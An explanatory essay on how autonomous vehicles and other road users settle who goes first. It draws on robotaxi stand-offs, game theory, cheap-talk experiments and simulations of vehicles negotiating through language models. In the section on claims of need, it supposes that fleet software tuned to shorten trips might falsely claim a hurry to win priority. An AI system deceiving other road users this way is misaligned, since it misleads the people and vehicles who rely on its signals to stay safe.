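# Yielding and signalling intent between autonomous vehicles and other road users

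## Who goes first: the conflict, the rules and the kinds of signal

Road users often want the same piece of road at the same moment, such as two cars at a junction, or a bus and a person stepping off the kerb. Markkula, Madigan and colleagues (2020) call this a space-sharing conflict in *Defining interactions*, a review that brings research on traffic encounters into one framework. They say two road users interact when an observer can interpret the behaviour of both as a response to the possibility of such a conflict. One of the two has to yield, which means letting the other go first.

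Traffic lights, signs and priority rules decide who goes first in most cases. In the rest, people work it out by slowing down, edging forward, waving or flashing their headlights. An autonomous vehicle has to take part in this exchange without a person at the controls. It must show whether it will yield or go, and its software must estimate whether the other road user will do what they have signalled. Engineers and researchers disagree about whether the best means is radio messages, the vehicle's own movement, lights and displays, claims that require the sender to give something up, or binding agreements. Markkula and colleagues cite crash research that found one driver's false assumption that another would yield was a key factor in fatal collisions at intersections.

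### The stand-off in Austin

In late October 2026, a video circulated showing three driverless taxis stuck on a narrow street in Austin, Texas. They were a Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, an Amazon Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab. The fullest account is *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), which the Chinese portal Ifeng (凤凰网) republished from a technology news site.

By that account, the video shows a street with parked cars along both sides, a white Waymo Jaguar and the box-shaped Zoox facing each other, and the Cybercab in the same jam. The person who filmed it said that the Waymo kept edging forward and would not give way, while the Cybercab tried to reverse and let the other side through. Several rounds of this did not free the street. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026), a post on a blog about driverless cars, embeds a video of the three vehicles, credits it to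 amused pedestrians and calls it the first three-way case on film, but does not name the city. Neither account includes comment from any of the three companies or explains how the street cleared. The two accounts are good enough evidence that the vehicles blocked each other, but too weak to establish what each one's software was doing.

The filmer's story is odd if it is right, because one vehicle pressing forward while another backs away should clear a street. With three vehicles in a single lane's width it may not, because a vehicle can back out only if the road behind it is free. A vehicle was blocked in this way in a second Austin case, in early November. Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, reproduces a Cybercab passenger's photographs of one Waymo facing the Cybercab and another close behind it. The passenger said the first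 Waymo had turned right at the light into the wrong lane. Although the law was clear about who was in the wrong, the Cybercab still had no room to move.

凤凰网 blames the October jam on companies running separate software, which leaves vehicles unable to negotiate priority with another brand's. That cannot be the whole explanation, since vehicles from one company get stuck too. KGO-TV's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) covers three Waymos that blocked a dead-end street on 6 December 2025 and kept residents from leaving. Two of them appeared to have touched, and the third, coming the other way, had stopped in front of them. Waymo's statement, quoted in California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*, described a minor contact during a multi-point turn, after which staff recovered the cars manually.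 So a small collision started that jam, and it is only partly a case of two vehicles each waiting for the other. In September 2023, robotaxis from General Motors' Cruise gridlocked a narrow street in Austin. Cruise said, according to Electrek (2023), that its fleet had converged on a busy area, where one car got stuck in an intersection partway through a turn and held up traffic in three directions.

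Since 2023, the number of vehicles has grown and there is no longer anyone to take over. 凤凰网 puts Waymo's Austin fleet at about 250 cars over 140 square miles, and calls Austin the only city in the world where all three companies carry passengers. Tesla's robotaxi registrations in Texas passed 1,000 in late October, according to Alvarez. In San Francisco, a technician ended the jam by getting into one of the Waymos and moving it, according to InsideEVs. The Cybercab, which opened to the public in September, has no steering wheel or pedals, as The Texas Tribune (2026) noted, and neither does the Zoox, so passengers in these vehicles cannot take over the driving.

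### The game of chicken, in seconds of delay

In a simple model of this conflict, vehicles A and B reach a gap that only one can use at a time, and each either goes or yields. Each vehicle's loss is measured in seconds of delay. If one goes and the other yields, the first loses nothing and the second loses 3 seconds. If both yield, each loses 5 seconds, because both have waited and still have to settle who goes first. If both go, they collide, which counts as a loss of 1,000 for each.

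| Loss to A / loss to B | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 0 / 3 |
| **A yields** | 3 / 0 | 5 / 5 |

Game theorists call this a game of chicken, after the dare in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. Each player prefers to go while the other yields, and the worst outcome by far is that both go.

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only its own choice. If A goes and B yields, switching to yielding would raise A's loss from 0 to 5, and switching to going would raise B's from 3 to 1,000. Neither gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium. The reverse, in which B goes and A yields, is also an equilibrium for the same reason. Both stopping is not an equilibrium, because either vehicle could save 5 seconds by going while the other stayed stopped.

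The table contains two good answers and no basis for choosing between them. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) models two vehicles in a tight space and cites recent news of robotaxi deadlocks. It treats this as a problem of equilibrium selection, in which both vehicles can compute the same two equilibria and still aim for different ones.

There is a third equilibrium, and it is the only one in which the two vehicles follow the same policy. In it each goes with some probability *p*, chosen so that the other has nothing to gain from either option. Suppose B goes with probability *p*. If A goes, it collides with probability *p* and otherwise loses nothing, so its expected loss is 1,000*p*. If A yields, it loses 3 seconds when B goes and 5 when B also stops, which makes 3*p* + 5(1 − *p*). Setting the two equal gives

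1,000*p* = 3*p* + 5(1 − *p*), and so *p* = 5 / (1,000 − 3 + 5) = 5/1,002, or about 0.5%.

Each vehicle therefore stops 99.5% of the time, and both stop in about 99% of meetings. Exactly one goes, the outcome everybody needs, in about 1%, and both go in roughly one meeting in 40,000. The expected loss is 4.99 seconds each, compared with 3 seconds for the vehicle that yields in either of the lopsided equilibria. Even the vehicle that has to yield is therefore better off with a settled order than without one.

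More caution makes this worse. Treating a crash as equal to losing 1,000 seconds, less than seventeen minutes, gives it far too little weight. If a crash is treated as equal to losing 100,000 seconds, the probability of going falls to 0.005%.

The 5 seconds also cover only one failed attempt, after which the two vehicles are still nose to nose and have to choose again. If each kept a 0.5% chance of going and chose again every five seconds, they would wait about eight minutes on average before either moved. Players who foresaw such a wait would accept more risk. Solving the repeated game with the same losses gives each vehicle a 7% chance of going at each attempt, and about one meeting in 28 then ends in a crash. No operator could run a fleet with that crash rate, so its engineers will keep the chance of driving into a contested gap near zero and accept the waiting.

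Real planning software rarely makes random choices, so identical vehicles are even more likely to choose the same action. If two copies of one program face mirror-image situations and use no random numbers, they make the same choice. Either both go or both stop, and any sensible designer prefers that both stop.

*Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (Kataria, Yan and Liu, 2026) reports simulations of two vehicles on crossing paths. The controller predicts where both vehicles will be over the next 1.5 seconds for each combination of accelerations. It scores each combination by departure from the desired speed, control effort and closeness to the other vehicle, and picks the one with the lowest total. When both vehicles started from rest in symmetric positions, both yielded, which avoided a collision but did not settle which would go first. When one started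 at 0.4 metres per second and the other from rest, the difference in speed was enough to settle the order.

The published algorithm suggests one way this can happen. It searches through the vehicle's own options first and, when combinations are equally good, keeps the first one it finds. If the list of options starts with braking, each vehicle's copy of the algorithm can choose a plan in which its own vehicle yields. Each plan is sensible on its own, but they conflict because both vehicles yield.

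Human drivers are less alike, and they do not weigh risk linearly. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, describes a model that values outcomes using prospect theory, an account of how people judge gains, losses and risks. In the model's equilibrium, one vehicle yields when the situation is unsafe. The model also matched the choices of human drivers in similar simulations more closely than a conventional game with linear costs did. People may escape a deadlock simply because one driver is slightly more impatient than the other.

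The Austin vehicles may not have been stuck for the reason in the model. They ran three different programs, and the person filming saw movement, whereas the model predicts that both vehicles stop. But different programs can all strongly avoid collisions, and that alone pushes *p* towards zero. Banafa, a technology expert whom California Insider quotes on the San Francisco case, similarly says that each car acts on its own to stay safe, and that too much caution in tight spots turns into indecision.

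### How a light or a priority rule breaks the tie

A traffic light coordinates two drivers without forcing either to obey. It gives both an external signal that means "go" for one when it means "stop" for the other.

The game theorist Robert Aumann called the general idea correlated equilibrium in work he began publishing in 1974. A device draws an outcome at random and recommends an action to each player. If no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey, the recommendations form a correlated equilibrium. Suppose a light shows green to A and red to B half the time, and the reverse the other half. A driver who sees green expects the other to stop, so she loses nothing by going and would lose 5 seconds by stopping. A driver who sees red expects the other to go, so she loses 3 seconds by stopping and would lose 1,000 by going. Both obey out of self-interest, even without fines. They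 lose an average of 1.5 seconds each, against 4.99 without the light, and they never both go.

A priority rule does the same job without the lamp. "Give way to traffic from the right" turns a fact both drivers can see into a recommendation for each of them. The rule works only if both drivers know it, see the same fact and expect each other to comply. It need not be fair or clever, and "give way to traffic from the left" would break ties equally well.

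Kataria and colleagues simulated a version of this. They replaced the symmetric game with one in which a leader chooses first, anticipating the other vehicle's best reply, and the other vehicle follows. From the same symmetric start that had left both vehicles yielding, the leader now went and the follower yielded. The leader could still yield when the predicted penalty for a collision became large enough. The researchers also made both vehicles leaders, as might happen if two manufacturers each assumed priority for their own cars. One of the two still yielded in the simulation, but a single scenario is too little evidence to rely on that.

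A driver at a green light compares the same two losses as before, with *p* now standing for the chance that the cross traffic runs the red. Going is the better choice only if *p* is below 5 in 1,002, so the driver must be at least 99.5% confident that the cross traffic will stop. People reach that level of confidence at traffic lights every day because nearly everyone obeys them. A wave from a stranger or a message from an unknown vehicle must give the driver the same confidence before it is safe to act on in one step.

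This calculation assumes that the car pulls out in one step. A car that edges out at walking pace and can still stop does not risk losing 1,000 seconds. If a wrong guess means only 20 seconds of braking and backing up, the tolerable chance of error rises to 5/22, about 23%, and a driver who is 80% sure can start to move. This is why so much negotiation on the road happens at low speed and a metre at a time.

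### Where the rules run out

Rules fail when the fact they depend on is missing or ambiguous, or when the road leaves no room to apply them.

At an American four-way stop, the first vehicle to arrive goes first, and in a tie the vehicle on the left yields to the one on its right. If four vehicles arrive together, each has another on its right, so the rule requires all four to yield. Near-ties are more common, and they are more awkward because two vehicles that stop a few tenths of a second apart may both measure themselves as first, or both as second.

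The law covers only some conflicts on narrow streets. Under California's Vehicle Code, when two vehicles cannot pass on a hill, the one going down must yield, reversing if necessary. On a level street between parked cars, as in Austin, there may be nothing comparable to the slope to determine who yields, so drivers rely on custom, and whoever is nearer to a gap usually pulls in. This is easy enough when both drivers can see the same gap, but harder when a third vehicle is stopped in front of it.

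There is a similar gap in the rules for merging. Where two lanes become one and neither has a give-way line, drivers in many places are supposed to alternate. Once one car has gone, this rule determines which lane goes next, but it doesn't determine which of the first two cars should go first.

A double-parked van creates a conflict because the driver behind it has to use the oncoming lane to get past, and traffic coming the other way has priority there. If that traffic is steady, the driver waits until someone chooses to make room, which no rule obliges them to do.

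Vans also cause a different failure, in which a traffic rule keeps autonomous cars from passing. Herger (2026), in *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*, describes 23 Waymos lined up behind a van on Brannan Street in San Francisco. The van had apparently parked in the traffic lane, and the Waymos did not cross a double solid line to pass it, though a human driver might well have. Better signalling would not have helped, because by this account no other road user was competing for the space.

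### The kinds of signal

When no rule decides who goes first, road users can rely only on the signals they give one another. A signal's form matters, as does the reason others have to believe it.

An implicit signal is information carried by movement. For example, a car that starts braking forty metres before a crossing shows the person waiting there that it will probably stop. An explicit signal is an act whose purpose is to inform, such as a wave through the windscreen, a horn, a headlight flash, a turn indicator, a lit panel on the outside of a vehicle or a radio message. Markkula and colleagues found that researchers distinguish the two differently. Movement meant as a message, such as creeping forward mainly to insist on going first, is hard to classify. Here, any signal carried by movement counts as implicit, whether or not it was intended.

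What stands behind a signal decides how much it should move the other side's estimate.

- A *free signal* costs nothing to send and binds nobody. Game theorists call it cheap talk. A driver who waves another through has spent nothing and can still change their mind.
- A *costly signal* has a price that makes it worth sending only for those of whom it is true. A driver who pays the toll for an express lane shows that the minutes saved are worth at least that much to them, because someone with time to spare would keep the money.
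- A *commitment* removes or penalises the option of acting against one's signal. A driver who reverses into a gap between parked cars has shown that the other may pass, and can no longer contest the road without first pulling out again.

Whether a signal is explicit or implicit does not determine whether it is backed by a sacrifice or a penalty. A turn indicator is explicit, and the driver gives up nothing by using it. Early braking is implicit, and the braking car loses a little time, which a driver bent on going first would not give up. A radio message can be an announcement that the sender gives up nothing to make, or it can be a commitment if a protocol penalises breaking it. The word "communication" covers all of these, so a proposal that vehicles should communicate with each other can be unclear unless it specifies which kind.

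A claim to priority is any signal that means "I am going first", such as a blast of the horn or a bumper pushed into the gap. Follow-through is doing what one has signalled, and it raises a signal towards the 99.5% required in the table. The wave through the windscreen works among neighbours because they have seen each other keep to it.

### Intent and need

A signal can express intent, which is what the sender is going to do ("I will stop"), or need, which is how much the sender would lose by waiting ("I am in a hurry"). Markkula and colleagues describe a line of research that treats signals in traffic as speech acts, which can, among other things, promise to let someone pass or request that someone speed up. A signal of intent works much like a promise or an announcement, while a signal of need gives the reason behind a request.

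The two solve different problems. Suppose that A has a passenger with a train to catch, so each second of A's time counts double. A then loses 6 by yielding and 10 if both stop, while B's losses stay at 3 and 5. There are still two equilibria in which one vehicle goes and the other yields, with a total loss of 3 if B yields and 6 if A yields. A clear signal of intent from either vehicle breaks the deadlock, but it may lead to the order with the larger loss. Choosing between the two orders by coin toss gives an average loss of 4.5. To choose the order with the smaller loss reliably, somebody has to learn that A's time is worth more.

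Signals of intent and signals of need also differ in how easily others can check them. When a vehicle signals that it will stop, everyone present can see within seconds whether it does, and a false signal puts the sender at risk of a crash too. Nobody at the roadside can see whether a passenger is late, so a false claim of hurry may never be discovered. If others make way for hurried vehicles, every vehicle gains by claiming to be in a hurry. Societies let ambulances signal need with a siren, which works because they forbid nearly everyone else to use one.

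One act can carry both meanings, or leave it unclear which it carries. A flash of the headlights may mean "go ahead" or "I am coming through". If the person filming was right, the Waymo in Austin showed that it meant to go by edging forward, but this didn't show whether anyone on board had a reason to go. In San Francisco, according to InsideEVs, none of the three Waymos seemed to have a passenger, so making them wait would have inconvenienced almost no one, while a delay would have inconvenienced the residents trying to leave the dead end.

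## The case for free signals between vehicles

When two vehicles cannot tell who should go first, the simplest remedy is for one of them to tell the other. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996), an introduction for economists to the theory of free messages, argues that such a message can be credible even though it is free to send. The message changes nobody's payoff by itself, but the listener acts on it, and that action affects both sides. If a false message leads the listener into a mistake that also hurts the speaker, the speaker has no reason to lie. A vehicle that wants the gap will therefore not always send whatever message gets it.

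Traffic fits this description well. In the game of chicken, the two vehicles' interests conflict over 3 seconds of delay, but both lose more than that in a stand-off and far more in a crash. If a vehicle tricks another into a gap that both then enter, it will be in the crash too. On this view, tolls, penalties and contracts solve a problem that vehicles mostly do not have, and a street like the one in Austin needs only a communication channel and a common vocabulary.

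### Two tests of a free message

Farrell and Rabin give two tests for a message about what the sender will do. A message is *self-committing* if the sender does best by acting on it once the listener believes it. It is *self-signalling* if the sender wants the listener to believe it when it is true and not when it is false. In their example, Susan and Roberto want to eat together in a town with three equally good restaurants, and Susan names one. If Roberto believes her, he will go there, so she will want to go there too. If she were going somewhere else, she would not want him to believe her, because they would miss each other. Her message passes both tests, so Roberto has good reason to believe it even though nothing backs it.

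In the game of chicken, both "I yield" and "I am going" are self-committing. Each message corresponds to one of the two equilibria in which one vehicle goes and the other yields, so once vehicle B believes vehicle A's message and responds to it, A would only lose by going back on it.

For the second test, compare what A loses when B expects the truth with what A loses when B expects the opposite.

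| A's loss | B expects A to yield, so B goes | B expects A to go, so B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A means to yield** | 3 | 5 |
| **A means to go** | 1,000 | 0 |

In each row, the loss is smaller when B is right. Both messages are therefore also self-signalling, and a vehicle with these losses can believe either one from a stranger.

The margins are very uneven, though. A vehicle that means to go loses 1,000 if B misunderstands it, while one that means to yield loses only 2 extra seconds. Suppose a line of cars will follow B through, so that yielding delays A by 20 seconds instead of 3. The top row then becomes 20 and 5. A vehicle that intends to stop now does better if B stops too, and it can make B stop by sending "I am going", so that message no longer passes the second test. The original dare between two drivers has the same feature, because the one who swerves alone is humiliated and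 would rather both had swerved. "I yield" is safer to believe in all these versions, because a vehicle that means to go never gains by sending it.

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that a message that fails the second test should persuade nobody. In his example, as Farrell and Rabin retell it, two hunters each choose between stag and rabbits. They score 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If they split up, the stag hunter gets nothing and the rabbit hunter gets 8. The announcement "I plan to hunt stag" is self-committing, but a hunter who secretly plans to hunt rabbits would also want the other to hunt stag, since that raises his own score from 7 to 8. Farrell and Rabin accept that the argument has force but still suspect that talking would help a good deal.

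Laboratory evidence falls between the two. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, reports a stag hunt in which pairs almost never reached the better outcome without messages and reached it 90% of the time when both players announced their plans. In that game, a player who hunted rabbits got the same score whatever the other player did. When Clark, Kay and Sefton changed the scores so that a rabbit hunter gained if the other player chose stag, players made the same announcements just as often, but their partners trusted them far less. People evidently notice when a player would announce the same plan whatever they intended to do.

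A free message also needs an agreed meaning. Farrell and Rabin point out that ignoring all talk is always an equilibrium, because speakers may as well make random noises if nobody listens, and nobody should listen if speakers make random noises. They find this outcome absurd for people who share a language. Software from two companies has no shared language until someone specifies one, and a signal that the two programs interpret in opposite ways, as they might a flash of the headlights, is worse than no signal. In theory, either meaning would work as long as both programs used the same one.

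### One speaker or two

If only A can signal, its signal settles the order at once. A signals that it is going, B relies on the signal and yields, and both lose less time than the 4.99 seconds that each loses on average without a settled order.

If both vehicles can signal, both may announce "I am going". Each message passes both tests when taken alone, but B cannot yield to A and also go as it announced. The vehicles still have a conflict over the gap, and must now resolve it by settling whose announcement to follow. Farrell and Rabin compare this to two people on a pavement who keep stepping the same way.

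Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, worked out how much talk can still achieve. His players announce their plans at the same moment. If one announces the role that fits the other's, they carry out what they said. If the announcements clash, they ignore them and are back where they started. With the losses used above, suppose each vehicle announces "I am going" with probability *q*, and a clash leaves each with the expected loss of 4.99. Announcing "I am going" then costs 4.99*q* on average, because it succeeds without loss whenever the other defers. Announcing "I yield" costs 3 when the other claims the gap and 4.99 when both defer. Setting the two equal gives

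4.99*q* = 3*q* + 4.99(1 − *q*), and so *q* = 4.99 / 6.98, or about 71%.

With one round of free messages, exactly one vehicle claims the gap in about 41% of meetings, compared with 1% without messages, and the expected loss falls from 4.99 to 3.57 seconds. A second round reduces the loss to 3.08 seconds, but it also makes each vehicle more likely to open with "I am going", which it now does 86% of the time because it can still yield later. Further rounds never bring the average loss below 3 seconds, which a vehicle could achieve by simply yielding. With a traffic light that favours each side half the time, the average loss is only 1.5 seconds.

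The economists Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989) tested this with paid volunteers in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*. In the battle of the sexes, two players want to make the same choice, but each has a different favourite. The game resembles two cars at a gap, where insisting on your favourite corresponds to going and accepting the other player's corresponds to yielding. In some sessions the players could not send messages, while in others one or both could first state which action they planned to take, without being bound by it. As is usual in such experiments, the organisers paired players anonymously and at random, so nobody could build a reputation with a particular partner. Crawford gives the share of pairs that coordinated in both this game and the stag hunt.

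| Messages before play | Battle of the sexes | Stag hunt (both choose stag) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | almost 0% |
| One player, one round | 95% | 53% |
| Both players, one round | 55% | 90% |
| Both players, three rounds | 63% | – |

When only one player could speak, pairs almost always settled on the outcome that player preferred. Letting both speak worked little better than letting neither speak, and two extra rounds of messages closed only part of the gap with one speaker, which Crawford considers very close to what Farrell's theory predicts. In the stag hunt, two speakers do better than one because the players need reassurance, not different roles, and they get more reassurance when both speak.

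A contested gap is a problem of the first kind, so vehicles should do best when only one of them signals. The 95% success rate is encouraging, but it doesn't measure road safety, because the volunteers risked only a few coins. In the earlier calculation, a car pulling out in one step could accept a failure rate of only 0.5%, a tenth of the rate here. A 5% failure rate would be good enough for a car that creeps forward and can still stop.

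Someone also has to decide which vehicle gets to signal. If it were whichever transmitted first, every vehicle would have an incentive to claim every gap from as far away as its radio reaches. Alternatively, an outside party, such as a roadside unit, could suggest who goes first. Crawford describes an experiment by Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio in which the players did not communicate and the organisers publicly suggested a non-binding outcome. Coordination rose from 40% to 98% when the suggestion was fair and efficient. When the suggestion favoured one side, players followed it only 16% of the time, so vehicles might ignore a roadside unit that always favours the same stream of traffic.

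Software could also use a trick that Farrell and Rabin mention in a footnote. Both sides name "odd" or "even" at the same moment. If the words match, the first player gets its preferred outcome, and if they differ, the second player does. When one side picks at random, the other can't improve its chances by choosing a particular word, so two free messages can replace a fair coin toss. Farrell and Rabin doubt that people would settle disputes this way, and expect each to argue for the outcome they prefer, but a program can be written to follow a standard. Each vehicle must send its word before receiving the other's, and both must know which of them counts as first. That shared knowledge could already break the tie, so the draw only makes the result fair.

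### Signals in simulated driving

Drivers continually watch each other and adjust, rather than announcing a move and then making it, and a signal matters because it changes what the other driver expects. *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) applies this idea to two merging drivers. Each driver has a plan for the next four seconds and a belief about where the other car will be, expressed as a probability distribution for each of 16 moments. Communication links one driver's plan to the other's belief. The model uses each driver's plan and belief to compute the chance of a collision. The driver keeps to the plan while that risk stays under a personal threshold and looks for a new one when it rises above.

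They justify the model partly by saying that game theory does not allow players to communicate. That claim is too strong, as Farrell's model shows, but it is a fair description of many of the games that traffic researchers have used.

In one simulation by Siebinga and colleagues, both cars started 50 metres from the merge point at 10 metres per second, and the left driver tolerated less risk. As expected, the left driver braked first and the right driver went ahead. The researchers then raised the left driver's lower threshold, the level of risk below which a driver relaxes and replans, from 0.2 to 0.3. After this small change, the supposedly cautious left driver accelerated and reached the merge point first. If a small difference that the other driver cannot see can change who goes first, watching the other car will sometimes not be enough, and an explicit "I yield" would provide the missing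 information. The simulation did not test this. The framework allows indicators and other explicit signals, but in the version they ran, each driver knew only the other's exact position and speed, and they did not fit the model to human data.

In *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) gave simulated cars a free signal and left them to discover a use for it. The cars learned by trial and error, with a reward for reaching their destination, a penalty for colliding and a smaller penalty for dawdling. Each car sensed its surroundings through a laser scanner, and the researchers deleted a share of its readings at random. At a junction copied from a real one, each car could also send a single bit, 0 or 1, with no meaning assigned in advance.

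The bit acquired a meaning, which the researchers measured by how much it revealed about a car's next action and how closely it tracked the car's heading. Both measures rose as the scanners got worse, because the cars could see less of what they needed and came to rely on messages. This suggests that free signals are most useful in fog, in glare or behind a parked van, where movement is hard to read.

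The experiment by Pal and colleagues is weaker evidence about cars competing for the same gap. All the cars ran the same policy and trained to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards, so none could gain by misleading another. Each car also received signals only from the car in front of it, which is seldom the one it is competing with. Pal and colleagues report how consistently the cars used the signalling bit, but not how many crashes it prevented. In a separate test at the same junction, cars left in order of arrival about 85% of the time, so much of the coordination may happen without messages.

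### Vehicles that negotiate in English

One bit can carry "I yield" or "I am going" but not a reason, a condition or a counter-offer. Since 2025 several groups have tried connecting vehicles through large language models instead. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025) make the general argument in *Automated Vehicles Should be Connected with Natural Language*. A message such as "I am slowing down because of an unsteady cyclist" takes less than 100 bytes. A person could read it, and so could any manufacturer's vehicle with a suitable model, whatever its sensors. This makes the idea attractive for streets where several companies run robotaxis.

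In *CoLMDriver*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a full driving system of this kind in simulation, on 92 tasks in which two to eight vehicles had conflicting routes. Vehicles whose planned paths come too close form a group and take turns sending messages. An evaluator running on one of the vehicles then scores the conversation for consensus, safety and efficiency and feeds its criticism into the next round, until the group agrees. One of the systems tested for comparison drove into the stand-off described in the previous section, with two cars stopped close together, each yielding to the other.

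The negotiating vehicles completed 80% of the tasks with a perfect score, compared with 72% for a rule-based method built on traffic norms and 13% for the same driving system without negotiation. The gain over the rule-based method came mostly from lane changes, where negotiation raised the success rate from 25% to 50%. At intersections, both methods succeeded 72% of the time, which fits the theory that negotiation adds little where a rule already determines who goes first.

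When Liu and colleagues let vehicles negotiate without first sorting them into groups, the vehicles kept stopping, covered about 10% of their routes and completed no tasks. Grouping alone raised the success rate to 65%, and the evaluator's feedback accounted for the rest of the improvement. So the result depends a good deal on the fixed speaking order and the evaluator, which are both ways of deciding whose message counts.

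*CoopReflect* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared vehicles with and without messaging more directly. The vehicles, controlled by the small language model GPT-4o-mini, could send any English message every half second of simulated time. In three of the scenarios, they had to resolve conflicting plans. The researchers tested them untrained, then after each had reflected on its own failures, and then after they had debriefed together. In a debriefing, one vehicle's model proposes a joint strategy, the others comment in turn, and each keeps a summary for later runs. The table gives the percentage of vehicles that reached their goal, then the percentage that collided. The rest ran out of time.

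| Vehicles | Overtaking | Merging | Leaving the highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, silent | 7 / 90 | 0 / 100 | 66 / 33 |
| Untrained, talking | 12 / 88 | 33 / 67 | 47 / 53 |
| Reflected alone, silent | 37 / 33 | 84 / 15 | 67 / 33 |
| Reflected alone, talking | 43 / 56 | 80 / 20 | 46 / 54 |
| Debriefed together, talking | 96 / 3 | 93 / 7 | 81 / 18 |

Messages between vehicles did not reliably help until the vehicles had learned together how to communicate. At the highway exit, messaging raised the collision rate among untrained vehicles from 33% to 53%. Sometimes the messages were useless, and sometimes they made sense to a human reader but the receiving vehicle did not act on them. The vehicles that did well had replaced elaborate sentences with short codes such as "hold" and "go", which are roughly the two messages in the game of chicken.

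The result in the last row is impressive, but it does not isolate the effect of speech, because Cui and colleagues did not test a silent version of the debriefed vehicles. The strategy agreed in a debriefing may include a priority rule that would have worked without any messages on the road. The untrained vehicles that failed also used a small model from 2024, and a current one might well do better without practice. Speed now looks like less of an obstacle. The original system needed about ten seconds of computing for each decision, but a much smaller model trained to imitate it took 0.2 seconds or less in these three scenarios, and reached the goal 89%, 100% and 97% of the time.

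In *MIND-CAVs* (Mondal, Feng and colleagues, 2026), vehicles send messages but do not bargain. Each vehicle sends its intended manoeuvre to a roadside server, which approves, revises or rejects it. In a simulated conflict between two cars that each wanted to cross into the other's side of the highway, this method took 39.5 seconds on average, compared with 44.7 when the cars could not communicate and 46.1 when a server handled requests in order of arrival. Each method was run only ten times, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Dangerously close passes were equally rare under every method, so the benefit in this conflict was shorter times and smoother driving.

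Liu's and Cui's vehicles pursue the best result for the group as a whole, and Cui and colleagues state that their vehicles aim to help each other. That assumption is reasonable within one company's fleet, but it is an open question whether vehicles from two companies would cooperate when both are carrying passengers who are late.

### Why free claims of need fail

The messages so far have been about intent, but the main objection to free signals concerns claims of need. Farrell and Rabin also have an example of this, in which an employer wants to give a demanding job to an able applicant and an easier one to a less able applicant. If each type prefers the job that suits it, the applicant can just say which type she is. But if the demanding job pays better and everyone wants it, every applicant claims to be able, and the employer learns nothing from the claim.

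Suppose that one vehicle in ten is carrying a passenger with a train to catch, and that others make way for any vehicle that claims to be in a hurry. Making the claim saves the hurried vehicle the equivalent of 6 seconds and an unhurried one the equivalent of 3, so all ten make it. The chance that a vehicle making the claim is really in a hurry is therefore still one in ten.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that free claims about private circumstances can work when the two sides disagree only a little. Suppose a merging car needs a gap somewhere between 0 (short) and 1 (long), with every length equally likely. The driver who makes room wants to leave exactly what the car needs, but the car would like 0.1 more. It cannot credibly state an exact figure, because it would always add a bit. It can credibly use two words, "short" for needs below 0.3 and "long" for needs above. A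 driver who hears "short" leaves 0.15, the average of that range, and one who hears "long" leaves 0.65. A car that needs exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is 0.25 from either gap, so it does equally well with either word. Cars that need more do better with "long". Cars that need less do better with "short", because the words are so vague that exaggerating would get them a gap too far above the one they want. If the merging car wanted 0.25 or more beyond its real need, its messages would carry no information.

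When two vehicles want the same gap, one gets it and the other has to wait. Each benefits from going first, whether or not its passenger is in a hurry. People may be more honest in such situations than the theory predicts. Farrell and Rabin cite bargaining experiments in which players who could talk did better than they could have if everyone lied whenever lying helped them, and they take this to mean that some people tell the truth anyway. It would be rash to expect the same of fleet software that engineers repeatedly tune to shorten trips.

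Within one fleet the problem mostly disappears, because the operator bears the delay of both vehicles and gains nothing when one of its cars deceives another. Between fleets, a claim of need has to be backed by more than the sender's word, such as a price for making it. The server in MIND-CAVs gives precedence to vehicles in an emergency class. Ordinary cars would have to be barred from that class for the same reason they are barred from using sirens.

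## The case for signalling through movement

Anyone on the street can see a car slow down, but a radio message helps only those who can receive and interpret it. On this view, a vehicle's motion should be its main signal to both people and other vehicles. Motion is also part of the action it signals. A car that brakes to a stop is already yielding, whereas one that transmits "I yield" could still take the gap at full speed.

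Five movement cues matter most. To show that it will yield, a vehicle can brake early or stop several metres short of where the other road user will cross. To show that it will go, it can hold its speed or, from a standstill, creep forward. Vehicles also shift sideways in their lane. *Using distributed simulations to investigate driver-pedestrian interactions and kinematic cues* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 58% of drivers said they move towards the middle of the road to show that they will not yield.

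In *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, Lee and Domeyer review a decade of research and conclude that people rely mainly on movement to decide whether to yield. In one study they summarise, drivers kept a verbal diary of lane changes on German motorways. Movement made up 42% of the cues the drivers described, the surrounding traffic 45%, and explicit signals such as indicators 13%.

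### What people read, and how early

Yang and colleagues linked a driving simulator in Leeds to a room with a street projected on its walls and floor, so that each of 32 drivers could meet a real pedestrian in real time. The pedestrian stepped out from behind a bus stop when the car was three to seven seconds away. The researchers told both the driver and the pedestrian to imagine they were late for a meeting.

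With gaps of five seconds or less, drivers either barely slowed or braked at roughly 3 m/s², with little in between. A car five seconds away at the 48 km/h limit needs to brake at only 1.3 m/s² to stop at the crossing. Drivers who yielded at that distance typically braked about twice as hard, which makes their intention to yield easier to see.

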